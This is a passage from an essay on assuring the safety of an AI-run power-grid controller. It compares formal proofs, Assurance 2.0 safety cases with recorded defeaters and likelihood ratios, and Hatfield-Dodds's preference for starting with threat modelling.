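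Public deliberation does not make the world model more accurate. A citizens' assembly can spend months carefully choosing a one-in-a-million limit, and the grid will still fail if the forecast is off by 9%. The assembly's approval might even make the certificate look more trustworthy than the model justifies.

### Safety cases that invite doubt

A safety case can put all this evidence in one place. For the grid, the main claim would be that the controller is safe enough to run this winter. Separate claims about the proof, the demand model, the backup and the specification would support it, each with its own evidence from testing, records or operating experience. A reader can then see that the proof supports only one branch of the argument.

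The Nimrod had a safety case too, so the format guarantees little. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter people's tendency to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Safety case authors must look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record each one with its answer. For the grid, one defeater would be that cold weather could disable generators just as demand peaks. The engineers must then refute it, change the design, or state openly that they accept the remaining risk.

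The method also involves comparing how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the claim is that demand always stays within the 5% band. If it is true, ten years of records will contain no exceptions. If demand instead leaves the band once every five years on average, there is still about a 14% chance of ten clean years. Clean records are about seven times more likely if the claim is true, so they are fairly good evidence for it. The proof passes the checker whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is exactly one and it gives the claim no support.

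The case for Assurance 2.0 is mainly theoretical so far, and people can record only the defeaters they think of. An author who wants quick approval may think of very few. It would help if someone whose job is to stop the approval wrote the defeaters.

### Why not start with the threats?

Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong. For the grid, an experienced dispatcher, a meteorologist and someone from the hospital could write a decent first list in an afternoon, without a formal language. It would very likely include cold fronts and frozen generators.

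He has a similar preference in software. With Hypothesis, his testing tool, developers state something that should always be true of a program, and the tool searches for inputs that make it false. They don't have to write a full specification first. He estimates that about a million developers use it.

The arithmetic in *Probing the Improbable* supports him on the grid. When nearly all the remaining risk comes from the world model, finding a missing hazard in an afternoon is worth more than spending a year improving the bound. But a list of threats can be as incomplete as a world model, and listing a hazard doesn't resolve it. BAE's engineers left many of the hazards they listed on the Nimrod unresolved. A dispatcher with a list also can't examine every schedule an AI might propose, including ones no person would have thought of, whereas a verifier can check them all against each threat written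 into the model.

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't reject this use, since he wants verification to be part of a portfolio. His objection applies most strongly to a team that builds the proof first and looks for threats afterwards. By then the team has a certificate to defend, and the hospital's representative will be asking to change a model that everyone else considers finished.
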